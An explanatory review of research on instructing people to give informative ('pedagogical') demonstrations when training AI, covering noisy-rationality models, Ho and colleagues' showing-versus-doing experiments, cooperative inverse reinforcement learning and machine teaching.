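# Instructing People to Give Informative Demonstrations When They Train AI

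## What it means to teach a machine on purpose

In learning from demonstration, people perform a task and an algorithm learns from the recording how to perform it too. The people can treat this as ordinary work or as teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, illustrate the difference with the example of cooking a chicken. Someone cooking one for dinner does it as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. If a novice is watching, the same cook might put the raw chicken in the pan and then wash their hands thoroughly where the novice can see. This doesn't change the dinner, but it gives the novice reason to think that contamination matters.

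Anyone who collects demonstrations for a machine has to decide which of the two to ask for. The right choice depends a good deal on how the machine uses the recording.

### How machines learn from people

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions from which a machine learns a task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish demonstrations from advice because a demonstrator has to carry out the task, while an adviser can just say "wash your hands after touching the chicken".

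The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it, which is called imitation learning. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded situation is an input, the demonstrated action is the correct output, and the algorithm fits a rule that maps one to the other. The method assumes that the expert acted optimally. A kitchen robot that learned this way from the conspicuous hand-wash would tend to scrub for as long as the teacher did, because the method does not treat the length of the scrubbing as emphasis.

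Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first estimates a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. The algorithm looks for a reward function that would make the observed actions sensible. The robot then plans its own actions to score well under that function. If the estimate is good, the robot can cope with a kitchen where the sink is in a different corner, because it has learned what the hand-washing was for.

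People can also supply evidence without demonstrating a task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, they compare two behaviours or answers and say which is better. Each judgement is called a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure for language models. Developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models, alongside fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reward learning is the common name for estimating a person's reward function from demonstrations, comparisons or other evidence.

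### The usual assumption about the person

To infer a reward function from a person's behaviour, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the reward function produces that behaviour. This assumption is called the algorithm's human model. For preference labels, it is called the preference model, and it is a formula for how likely each label is, given the reward function.

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality. People mostly choose what is better by their own lights, they make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula can cover demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of input, if each counts as a choice from a set of options. In its simple form, the probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c* from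 the set *C* is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a cook who has just handled raw chicken can wash their hands, for a reward of 2, or reach straight for the salad, for a reward of 0. When β is 0, the cook is equally likely to do either. When β is 1, the cook washes with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, and when β is 3, the cook washes more than 99% of the time. For a given β, only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probabilities.

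The learner applies the formula in reverse. Suppose it is considering two reward functions. Under the first, contamination matters and the numbers are those above. Under the second, contamination is irrelevant and washing only wastes a little time, so washing is worth −1 and the salad is worth 0. A cook with the second reward function would wash about 27% of the time. If the learner starts at even odds, seeing one hand-wash raises the probability of the first reward function to about 77%, and seeing another on a different evening raises it to about 91%. Putting the bird in the oven doesn't change the odds, because both kinds of cook do that. A demonstration is therefore informative to the extent that it contains actions that would be unlikely if the learner's other hypotheses were true, and a cook who is only making dinner has no reason to include many of them.

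The learner's inference also depends on which options the person had. In a comparison these are the two behaviours the person was shown, but in a demonstration they are all the courses of action the person could have taken, and the learner has to guess what these were. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. The larger set of options can also make a demonstration more informative. In their example, a person walks around a rug to reach a goal. The demonstration gives information about whether reaching the goal is good, because the person could have stopped somewhere else, while a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal does not.

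Researchers still routinely use the formula. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to both demonstrations and comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decisions in RLHF, where β is normally a fixed number that represents how noisy the feedback is overall.

Using a single β for the whole task hides a problem for teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the path sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care very much but be unable to attend to three things at once. The paper gives each feature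 of the task its own β. When a feature's β is close to zero, the demonstrations are about equally likely whatever that feature's weight in the reward function. More recordings of the same kind will not help the robot learn that weight, so the person has to do something different.

### Literal and pedagogical demonstrations

In a literal demonstration, a person tries only to do the task well, like the cook making dinner. A person giving a pedagogical demonstration chooses actions to inform an observer, even if they are less efficient. In mathematical models, the pedagogical demonstrator favours the actions most likely to lead the observer to the right reward function.

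Each kind has a matching learner. A literal learner assumes that the person is only doing the task, as standard IRL does. A pedagogy-assuming learner, which some papers call pragmatic or pedagogic, assumes that the person chose each action to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that knows it may use the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking to a destination is as likely to take the grass as the pavement. A person who is teaching will always take the grass, to show the robot that it is allowed.

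When the robot sees someone keep to the pavement, what it infers depends on its model of the human. Suppose it starts at even odds that the grass is forbidden, and there is no noise. The literal learner raises that probability to two thirds, because it expects the person to take the pavement with certainty if the grass is forbidden and with a one-half chance if it is allowed. The pedagogy-assuming learner raises it to one, because a teacher would have used the grass if that were allowed.

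A learner draws the wrong conclusions when its model of the human does not fit the actual person, a mismatch known as misspecification. A learner that assumes the walker was teaching draws far too strong a conclusion if the walker was merely walking, while a literal learner draws too weak a conclusion if the walker was teaching.

A literal learner can also make a more harmful mistake. Suppose the cook, wanting to be understood, washes already clean hands a second time. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can explain the extra wash only as a mistake or as a sign that washing is valuable in itself. If it sees the extra wash often enough, it will infer that washing is valuable in itself. Psychologists have long studied a similar effect in children, called over-imitation, in which a child copies parts of a demonstration that are irrelevant to the goal.

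What counts as informative depends on the learner. Researchers in machine teaching compute the set of examples from which a given learning algorithm learns best. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) shows that a successful demonstration can be far from a useful one. The study used scripted, simulated demonstrations of grasping and of inserting a peg, all of which completed the task. Robots learned far less well from sets in which the path, the angle of contact or the timing varied than from sets in which all three stayed the same. These robots learned by imitation, and consistent demonstrations probably help such learners most. A roundabout path that would give an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm valuable evidence may only be noise to them. People who are asked to teach well therefore also need to be told what kind of learner they are teaching.

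### Four ways to change what teachers do

Studies of human teaching often change several things about the teacher's situation at once. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. One group read "The reward is at location X" and earned a bonus based on the number of correct goals they reached. The other group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X" and earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. The second group knew that someone would learn from them, would gain from that person's success, and had been told to show the location. Any or all of these could explain a difference between the groups.

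Awareness means knowing only that a machine will learn from what one does. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) came close to isolating it. Participants accepted or rejected proposed splits of $10, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI, without explaining how it would learn or suggesting what to teach it. In a second experiment, one group knew that only other people would face the AI they trained, which removed the most obvious selfish motive. An awareness study can show that people act differently once they know they are training a machine, but not what payment, instruction or practice would have added. It also leaves open whether people are making their ordinary preferences easier to read or displaying different ones.

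An incentive rewards the teacher when the learner does well. It always involves awareness, since people can't respond to such a bonus without knowing that there is a learner. An incentive study can show how much effort people will put into teaching when they are rewarded for it. But if they still teach badly, the study cannot show whether instruction or coaching would have given them the skill they lacked.

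Instructions vary in how specific they are. "Show your partner" asks people to teach but doesn't tell them how. The robot in Merker and colleagues' system gives far more specific guidance. It reports what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and the person then gives further demonstrations with that in mind. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study preference labels, and in one experiment they changed only the wording of the question. They aimed to change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. An instruction study can show what people are able to do once they know what to convey, but not whether awareness or a bonus would have led them to do it without instruction, or whether they would improve with practice.

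Coaching gives teachers practice with feedback on how informative their demonstrations are. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, give a reason to expect this to matter: people who teach robots typically cannot see what the robot knows or has learned, so they have little to correct themselves by. Sun and colleagues coached ten novices through a headset that displayed a target path, a grip and a speed limit, and showed red when the novice strayed from them. They chose these targets because robots had learned well from demonstrations that followed that pattern. Ten other novices made the same number of practice demonstrations without the display, so a difference between the groups cannot be due to repetition alone. But the display also gave instructions, since it showed people where to move and how fast. A coaching study can show that people are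 able to learn the skill, but unless it includes a group that receives the same content in writing, it cannot show how much of the gain written instructions would have produced. It also does not show what people do when they are only aware that their demonstrations should be informative, or only paid well to make them so.

### What the evidence has to answer

Any evaluation of these interventions should first establish whether the learner ends up closer to what the person wants. Experimenters can check this because they decide in advance what the person wants. In their second experiment, Ho and colleagues told participants which coloured tiles were safe, then measured how far the reward function recovered by an IRL algorithm was from the true one. Sun and colleagues counted how often a robot completed the task after learning from each person. Such measures are more useful than evidence that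 people changed their behaviour or came to behave more as a model predicts, since either can happen without the learner getting closer to the goal.

The other question is whether an overseer, the person who checks the trained system, can still tell if it has learned what people want. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the true reward function to compare with the learned one. The overseer has recordings of what people did and labels of what they preferred, and the instructions changed both. If the machine's behaviour agrees with this evidence, the machine may have learned what people want. Or the instructions may have made people act more like the learner's model of human behaviour, and the agreement would disappear if the same people cooked dinner without trying to teach the machine.

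## A mathematical model of the informative demonstration

Predicting when deliberate teaching will help a machine requires a precise account of what makes one demonstration more informative than another. Ho and colleagues built such an account from the noisy-rationality formula. Their model starts with how people act when they are only doing a task and calculates what a literal learner would infer from those actions. The teacher then chooses a demonstration based on what that learner would infer from it.

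### From doing to showing

Ho and colleagues apply the formula to one action at a time. Someone in situation *s* with reward function *r* takes action *a* with probability

$$P_{\text{doing}}(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, Q_r(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta \, Q_r(s,a'))}$$

Here *Q* is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter β is the same as before. A demonstration *d* is a sequence of such actions, so its probability is the product of the actions' probabilities. If a path has three moves and the person makes each one 90% of the time, they take the whole path about 73% of the time.

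The learner sees the demonstration and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the reward function:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{doing}}(d \mid r) \, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P_{\text{doing}}(d \mid r') \, P(r')}$$

*P(r)* is the probability the learner gives each reward function before it has seen anything. Ho and colleagues make these probabilities equal. The term on the left is the posterior, the learner's belief after the demonstration.

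So far this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. What Ho and colleagues add is a teacher who knows the true reward function and prefers demonstrations that give it a high posterior:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(d \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{d'} P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid d')^{\alpha}}$$

The number α sets how strong this preference is. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from all the candidate demonstrations. When α is 1, the teacher picks each one with probability proportional to the posterior it would produce, so a demonstration that leaves the learner 80% sure is twice as likely as one that leaves it 40% sure. When α is very large, the teacher almost always gives the most convincing demonstration.

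The equation comes from an earlier paper, *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014), which proposed it for a teacher who knows a concept and chooses examples of it. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with even numbers. If numbers can repeat, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely draws from the even numbers, but a learner who sees the first set will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". Suppose the learner is considering only that concept and "even numbers up to 1,000". Three random draws will always be 2, 2, 2 under the first concept, but only once in 125 million times under the second. The draws 2, 18, 202 are impossible under the first concept, so the learner can conclude that the second is correct.

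Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so the teacher favours good examples but doesn't always choose the best one. They had a practical reason for not making the teacher always choose the best example. Doing so relies on knowing exactly how the learner reasons, and a teacher who merely favours good examples does better when that assumption is wrong.

Their learner also knows that it has a teacher, so each side's best choice depends on the other's. In one of their games, the teacher marks two points inside a rectangle and the learner guesses the rectangle. A learner who expects the points to be in opposite corners will draw the tightest rectangle around them, and a teacher who expects this will mark opposite corners. In general, such mutual expectations have more than one solution, and where the reasoning starts determines which one it reaches. The model of Ho and colleagues avoids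 this complication because its reasoning stops at a teacher who addresses a literal learner.

### Two routes to one goal

An example with invented numbers shows how the equations work. Suppose a person wants to reach one of two goals, X or Y, and two routes lead to X. Someone who wants X takes each route half the time. Someone who wants Y ends up at X by mistake with probability 0.02 by the first route and 0.10 by the second. The learner initially considers both goals equally likely. After seeing the person take the first route, it believes they want X with probability 0.50/(0.50 + 0.02), or 0.96. After seeing the second route instead, it believes this with probability 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10), or 0.83.

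The second route might be easier to take by mistake because of where it begins. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a grid of six squares, where the start is diagonal to both goals and each goal is two steps away. One route to X goes through a square next to both goals, so someone heading for Y could easily enter that square and then make one wrong move. The other route leads away from Y at the first step. A person heading for X therefore has reason to avoid the shared square only if they also want to be understood.

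A teacher with α = 1 chooses the clearer of these two routes 0.96/(0.96 + 0.83), or 54%, of the time. Setting α to 10 raises both posteriors to the tenth power, which increases the share to 81%.

The effect on the learner is surprisingly small. If the demonstrator chooses between the routes at random, the learner's belief in X averages 0.897. A teacher with α = 1 raises that average to 0.902, which hardly justifies an instruction, and a teacher with α = 10 raises it to 0.937. In this example, asking people to teach would help the learner much only if they picked the clearer route quite consistently.

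### Detours, variety and loops

The same reasoning predicts what teaching should look like. In the task where people had to show which coloured tiles were safe, white tiles were worth nothing and a yellow tile was the goal. Orange, purple and blue tiles were each either harmless or lost the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. The colours matter to someone doing the task only if they lie on the way to the goal, but someone showing the task has to convey whether each of the three is safe.

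Suppose β is 1 and a person can step on either an orange tile or an equally convenient white one. If orange is harmless, the person steps on it half the time. If stepping on it loses them two points, they do so about 12% of the time. A learner that sees the person step on orange therefore becomes 81% sure that orange is safe. Seeing them step on white makes the learner only 64% sure that orange is dangerous, because people also step on white half the time when orange is harmless. A teacher will therefore take detours to cross safe colours, and such a path can be more informative than the shortest one.

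If both orange and purple are safe, the learner also learns more from a varied path. Stepping on orange twice makes it 95% sure about orange but leaves it at 50% on purple, so it gives a probability of about 47% to both colours being safe. One step on each colour raises this to 65%. The teacher prefers variety for the same reason that {2, 18, 202} is a better set of examples than {2, 2, 2}.

Loops occur when a person can repeat an informative action with little effort. Suppose a person standing next to goal Y walks away from it, and someone who wanted X would be twice as likely to do this as someone who wanted Y. The odds in favour of X double. If the person can return to the same square by a move that is equally likely under both goals, they can walk away again and double the odds again. From even odds, the learner's belief in X rises to 67%, 80% and then 89% after three moves away from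 Y. But if each step carries a large penalty, the return move may be evidence for Y, because someone who wanted X would avoid the extra steps. Ho and colleagues therefore predict loops when the penalty for extra steps is negligible. People who were asked to show a task produced all three patterns.

### Planning over what the learner believes

In the 2016 model, the teacher's equation contains the learner's posterior but not the teacher's own reward. Setting α to 0 therefore produces a teacher who picks paths at random, including paths to the wrong goal, rather than one who simply does the task. With a large α, the teacher will give up any amount of reward for a slightly more convincing path. The model limits this only by excluding paths that are too long or that someone doing the task would almost never take.

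Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced the choice among whole paths with step-by-step planning. The teacher keeps track of the situation and of the learner's current belief, *b*, and each action can change both. The reward for a step is

$$R_{\text{show}} = r(s, a, s') + \kappa \, [\, b'(r) - b(r) \,]$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for the task, where *s′* is the situation after the action. The second is the rise in the learner's belief in the true reward function, multiplied by a weight κ. When κ is 0, the teacher only does the task. As κ grows, the teacher will give up more of the task's reward to inform the learner.

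In the example with two routes, the clearer route raises the learner's belief by 0.46 and the other by 0.33. If the clearer route earns the teacher one point less and the learner's inferences stay the same, the teacher should take it only if κ is above about 7.8. The formula also predicts when a teacher will stop looping. Suppose each loop doubles the odds, as above, and loses the teacher one point, and κ is 10. The first loop is worth 1.7 points, the second 1.3 and the third 0.9, so the teacher makes two loops and moves on. The belief can't rise above 1, so the gains from repetition always shrink eventually.

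The later model also covers tasks whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, give the example of showing someone how to use a poor-quality can opener. The opener may fail, but exaggerated movements can still convey how it is supposed to work, because the observer learns from what the person is trying to do as well as from the result. A model in which the teacher picks a fixed path in advance cannot represent this kind of demonstration.

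The mathematics does not require the teacher to be honest. Ho and colleagues note that the same framework can describe someone who wants to hide their intentions. One would replace the term for belief in the true reward function with a term for some other belief. A demonstrator who wants a machine to learn a more flattering version of their preferences would plan the same way as one who wants it to learn the real ones.

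### A game with a shared payoff

In these models, the researcher decides how much the teacher cares about informing the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead derives the value of teaching from what the robot will do afterwards. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which the human knows, but the robot starts out knowing only how likely each value of θ is. Both players see the situation and each other's actions. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) puts it, the human has "an incentive to behave informatively so that R [the robot] becomes more helpful".

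Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does not model informative demonstrations, because it assumes that the human acts as an expert who ignores the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, brewing a cup of coffee efficiently while the robot watches is a poor way to teach it, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

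The proof uses an example about office supplies. The human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It starts out believing that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and it assumes that the human is an ordinary expert.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, estimates it as the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two items are equally valuable.

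| The human makes | Worth | Robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 paperclip and 1 staple | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ), so one of each is better once θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it remains better up to 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Outside this range, which is 89% of possible values, the expert's action is also the best one for teaching. The theorem therefore shows that expert demonstrations need not be best, even for a robot that expects them, but it doesn't imply that they are usually bad.

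Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a robot learned about rewards on a grid. They compared a computed expert with a computed teacher, whose path balanced earning reward against matching the pattern of behaviour the robot would associate with the true reward function. The expert went straight to the best location and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that location was. In the example they show, the teacher visited both good locations. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot that learned from the teacher lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately.

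The benefit depended on how rational the robot assumed the human to be. If it assumed people act at random, it learned nothing from any path. If it assumed they act perfectly, many reward functions predicted the same path, and the teacher could not distinguish them. The robot did best with an assumption in between. Similarly, in the two-route example, if the learner thought people who want Y were ten times less likely to stray onto either route, its posteriors would be 0.996 and 0.980, and the choice of route would hardly matter.

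Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations suited to fast learning, whatever the software assumes. This is a prediction about people, but their simulation had no human participants. The best pair of strategies also requires the two players to coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, as if someone could program both of them. The researchers call this "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest that such solutions could help train people to teach better.

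At first, it was practical to compute solutions only for very small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that is exponentially faster and doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. In the larger problems this method could solve, the human still taught, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching. Milli and Dragan use the same kind of game to compare pairings of literal and pedagogical humans and robots.

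### Computing the best lesson

Machine teaching is the problem of finding the best possible set of examples, regardless of how a person would behave. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the potential gain with a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, to within 0.001, from examples labelled as above or below it. With random examples, the learner needs about 1,000. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

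In general, the teacher solves one optimisation problem that contains another. In the inner problem, the learning algorithm produces a result from a set of examples. In the outer problem, the teacher looks for a set that brings this result close enough to the target. The teacher usually tries to minimise the number of examples, but may also take into account the effort or danger of producing them. Even simple versions of the problem can be computationally intractable, so researchers often settle for approximations.

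Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply machine teaching to demonstrations. They look for the fewest demonstrations from which the learner will behave as well as the teacher. The learner can't identify the exact reward function, because infinitely many reward functions explain any given behaviour. From each demonstrated action, the learner infers that this action was at least as good as every alternative in that situation, which rules out some reward functions. The algorithm lists everything that the teacher's complete behaviour would rule out, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that rules out the most of what remains on the list.

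One of their examples has six cells, one of them grey, with the goal in the top left corner. A demonstration from one starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white. From the top right corner, the demonstrator takes a longer route to avoid the grey cell. This shows that grey is worse by enough to justify the detour, and the learner gets as much information from it as from seeing the demonstrator's behaviour from every cell.

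In both demonstrations, the demonstrator acts as an ordinary expert would and teaches only through the choice of where to start. This suggests that instructing people to perform the task normally, in a situation chosen to be revealing, would avoid some of the risks of exaggeration. There would be no second hand-wash for a literal learner to misread or an imitation learner to copy.

### What the teacher has to know

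All these models assume that the teacher knows the true reward function and can act on it. In the Bayesian models, the teacher also knows which reward functions the learner is considering, what probability the learner assigns to each, and how noisy it assumes people to be. The teacher can predict exactly how each action will change the learner's belief, which requires knowing what the learner can see and which alternatives it assumes the person had. In the cooperative game, the teacher must also predict how the robot will act on what it has learned.

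A teacher who misunderstands how the learner learns can do harm. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learner that fits a straight line through the origin and shrinks its estimate of the slope towards zero, as many algorithms do to avoid overreacting to small amounts of data. From a single point (*x*, *y*), it estimates the slope as *xy*/(*x*² + λ), where λ is the strength of the shrinkage. The teacher wants to teach a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1. An accurate point, (1, 1), would lead such a learner to 1/2, so the teacher exaggerates and gives (1, 2). If λ is really 2, the learner arrives at 2/3, which is wrong but better than the 1/3 it would have got from the accurate point. If the learner does not shrink its estimates, the exaggerated point teaches it a slope of 2, when the accurate one would have taught it the correct slope of 1.

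Feedback can make up for some of this missing knowledge. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) compared two teaching algorithms that chose each demonstration after observing the learner. The first knew the learner's update rule and exact current state, while the second did not know the rule and had only a noisy estimate of how the learner would currently behave. In a simulated driving task, the second did nearly as well as the first, and both taught much faster than an algorithm that picked demonstrations at random. To teach as the second algorithm did, a person would need to see what the robot currently does, but people who teach robots usually cannot.

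## Experiments that compare showing a task with doing it

People can't calculate a learner's inferences the way the teachers in these models do, but they may still teach roughly as the equations predict. In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether they do with two experiments in which some people did a task and others showed it to a partner.

### Three goals on a small grid

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and excluded one because of missing data. Everyone first searched the grid for a hidden reward. The researchers then split the participants into a doing group and a showing group. People in the doing group earned a bonus based on the goals they reached themselves. People in the showing group had to show a randomly matched partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well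 that partner did.

The three goals were marked &, % and #. A player could reach & by going up and then right, or by going right and then up. More of the moves on the second route would also make sense for someone heading to #, so the model predicts that a teacher will go up first. The partner could learn where the reward was from the endpoint of either route, so people had little obvious reason to prefer one.

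The players had three rounds with & as the goal and three with %. For each goal, the showing group took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of the three rounds (61%), compared with 1.05 (35%) for the doing group. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference (p < 0.001). Still, people who were trying to show the goal took a less clear route in about two rounds out of five.

For the third goal, #, the model predicted no difference between the groups. But the showing group zigzagged more, changing direction more than once in an average of 0.83 rounds, compared with 0.26 in the doing group. Ho and colleagues tested this only after noticing it in the plotted paths, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had predicted. They suggest that people were trying to show they were moving "directly" towards the goal, since alternating between up and right is the closest path to a straight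 diagonal on a grid. A human partner might read the zigzag that way, but the learner in the model would gain little from it.

This experiment shows that people changed their routes, but not that the change helped anyone. A reviewer of Ho and colleagues' draft asked whether the partners did better after seeing the clearer routes, but the published paper gives no results for the partners. The second experiment does measure learning.

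### Showing which tiles are safe

The second experiment used the task with safe and dangerous coloured tiles. The researchers again recruited 60 people and analysed data from 58, with 29 in each group. Participants received $1, plus 2 cents for every point.

Before the groups separated, everyone practised with all eight possible reward functions. They first stepped on tiles to find out which colours lost them points, then used this knowledge on a new grid without feedback. The people who later taught had therefore just spent eight rounds in much the same position as their learner. People who record demonstrations for a machine rarely get that experience.

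Ho and colleagues then told both groups which colours were safe, and both groups earned points for their own moves. The showing group's instruction began "Show your partner that". People in this group were also told that a partner would watch their moves without seeing the points, then use what they had learned on a different grid. The partner's points would be added to the demonstrator's bonus. In the end, the researchers paid everyone in the showing group as if the partner had done as well as possible.

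The showing group spread its visits over more colours, with an average entropy of 0.50 against 0.39 in the doing group. Entropy is zero when every visit is to the same colour and rises as the visits become more evenly spread. These averages probably understate the difference, because only four of the eight reward functions have more than one safe colour. After first reaching a coloured tile, the showing group also spent slightly more of its remaining moves on coloured tiles, 87% against 82%.

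The groups differed most in how often participants returned to squares they had already visited. The showing group averaged 1.38 returns per round, compared with 0.10 for the doing group. Some participants took paths of more than 25 steps.

The showing group lost no points on average by doing this. White tiles and safe coloured tiles were both worth zero, and there was no penalty for extra steps, so a detour across safe colours didn't lower the score. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when it takes only a little time and effort, but not how much reward they would give up to do so.

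Another reviewer of the draft asked whether the showing group might just have acted more randomly, since an erratic path also covers more tiles. In the published paper, the researchers gave the ordinary planning model whatever amount of noise fit best. The teaching model still described the showing group better, while the ordinary model described the doing group better. The parameter α measures how strongly a teacher prefers convincing paths. Its best-fitting value for the showing group was 1 for five of the eight reward functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. These people favoured informative paths, but for most reward functions they did not reliably pick the best one.

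### What a standard algorithm learned from the recordings

Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to an existing algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL. It assigns a number to each tile colour and adjusts these numbers step by step to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Like the learner in the teaching model, it is a literal learner, but it can give a colour many different values, while the model's learner chooses among eight reward functions.

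The algorithm's learned numbers were closer to the true ones when it learned from the showing group than from the doing group, and the same was true of paths that the two models generated. This was early evidence that deliberate teaching can help an algorithm that doesn't assume the demonstrator is teaching. The paper presents the comparison in a chart, without a statistical test.

Distance is an imperfect measure of what the algorithm got right. Suppose a dangerous tile is worth −2. Estimates of −4 and 0 are both off by two points, but only the second would lead an agent to walk across the tile. One reviewer suggested measuring how much reward an agent would collect by following the learned numbers, which would have distinguished the two errors.

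A more important detail of the method is that the researchers did not allow the algorithm to give any tile except the goal a value above zero. A person who steps back and forth between orange and purple is showing that both are safe, but a literal learner could also conclude that stepping on them is good in itself, as with the cook's second hand-wash. With the restriction, the algorithm could at best conclude that the tiles were harmless, which was correct. The result therefore supports asking people to teach when the designer already knows which kinds of mistake to rule out. It is much weaker evidence about a learner that may treat emphasis as a goal.

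### What human viewers learned

In 2018, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recordings from the tile experiment to 1,856 new participants. Each viewer watched one recording, judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They gained or lost 5 cents for each answer. The researchers told half the viewers that their partner knew they were watching and "is trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous". This description was false for half of the viewers who were given it. The other group was not given this information. Two viewers from each group watched each recording.

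Recordings from the showing group raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5, a good deal more than telling viewers that they had a teacher, which raised the odds by a factor of 1.14. If viewers would otherwise be right 75% of the time, seeing recordings from the showing group would bring them to about 82%, and being told they had a teacher would bring them to about 77%.

Viewers' confidence rose by 3.3 points when the demonstrator had been showing the task, and by 3.6 points when viewers were merely told so. Being told therefore raised confidence about as much as real teaching did, but it raised accuracy much less. The analysis found no sign that the false description hurt accuracy, though it was not precise enough to rule out a modest difference. Milli and Dragan later used recordings from the tile task to examine whether machines should interpret a demonstration as showing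 the task or just doing it.

In their longer paper on communicative demonstrations, Ho and colleagues also calculated what several ideal learners would conclude from the recordings. A literal learner, one that assumed the demonstrator was teaching, and one that was unsure which kind of demonstrator it was watching all learned more from the showing group. But these learners considered only the eight reward functions in which each colour was worth 0 or −2, and the human viewers could answer only "safe" or "dangerous". Like the IRL algorithm, neither the ideal learners nor the viewers could conclude that a safe tile was a reward.

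### When teaching has a price

The longer paper adds a task in which informative actions could lose points. The grid contained green "jumper" tiles, which sometimes carried a player two squares instead of one. Strong jumpers did this 75% of the time and weak ones 25%. Players lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile, and they gained 50 for reaching the goal. Of 80 participants, 39 did the task and 41 had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Each person in the showing group won 50 points if their partner answered correctly and lost 50 otherwise.

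The showing group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the doing group. The odds that a jump was risky, meaning that the player could land on a red tile, were also about 2.7 times as high in the showing group.

A risky jump can inform a viewer even if it fails. Trying to leap over a red tile is foolish if the jumper is weak, so someone who tries it presumably believes that the jumper is strong. A viewer who only counted how often the jumps succeeded would learn nothing extra from the risk. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who expected that kind of viewer, and it jumped more often than someone doing the task but did not take more risks. The people in the showing group did take more risks, which suggests that they expected viewers to reason about their intentions. An algorithm that learns only from outcomes would miss the information conveyed by the choice to take a risk.

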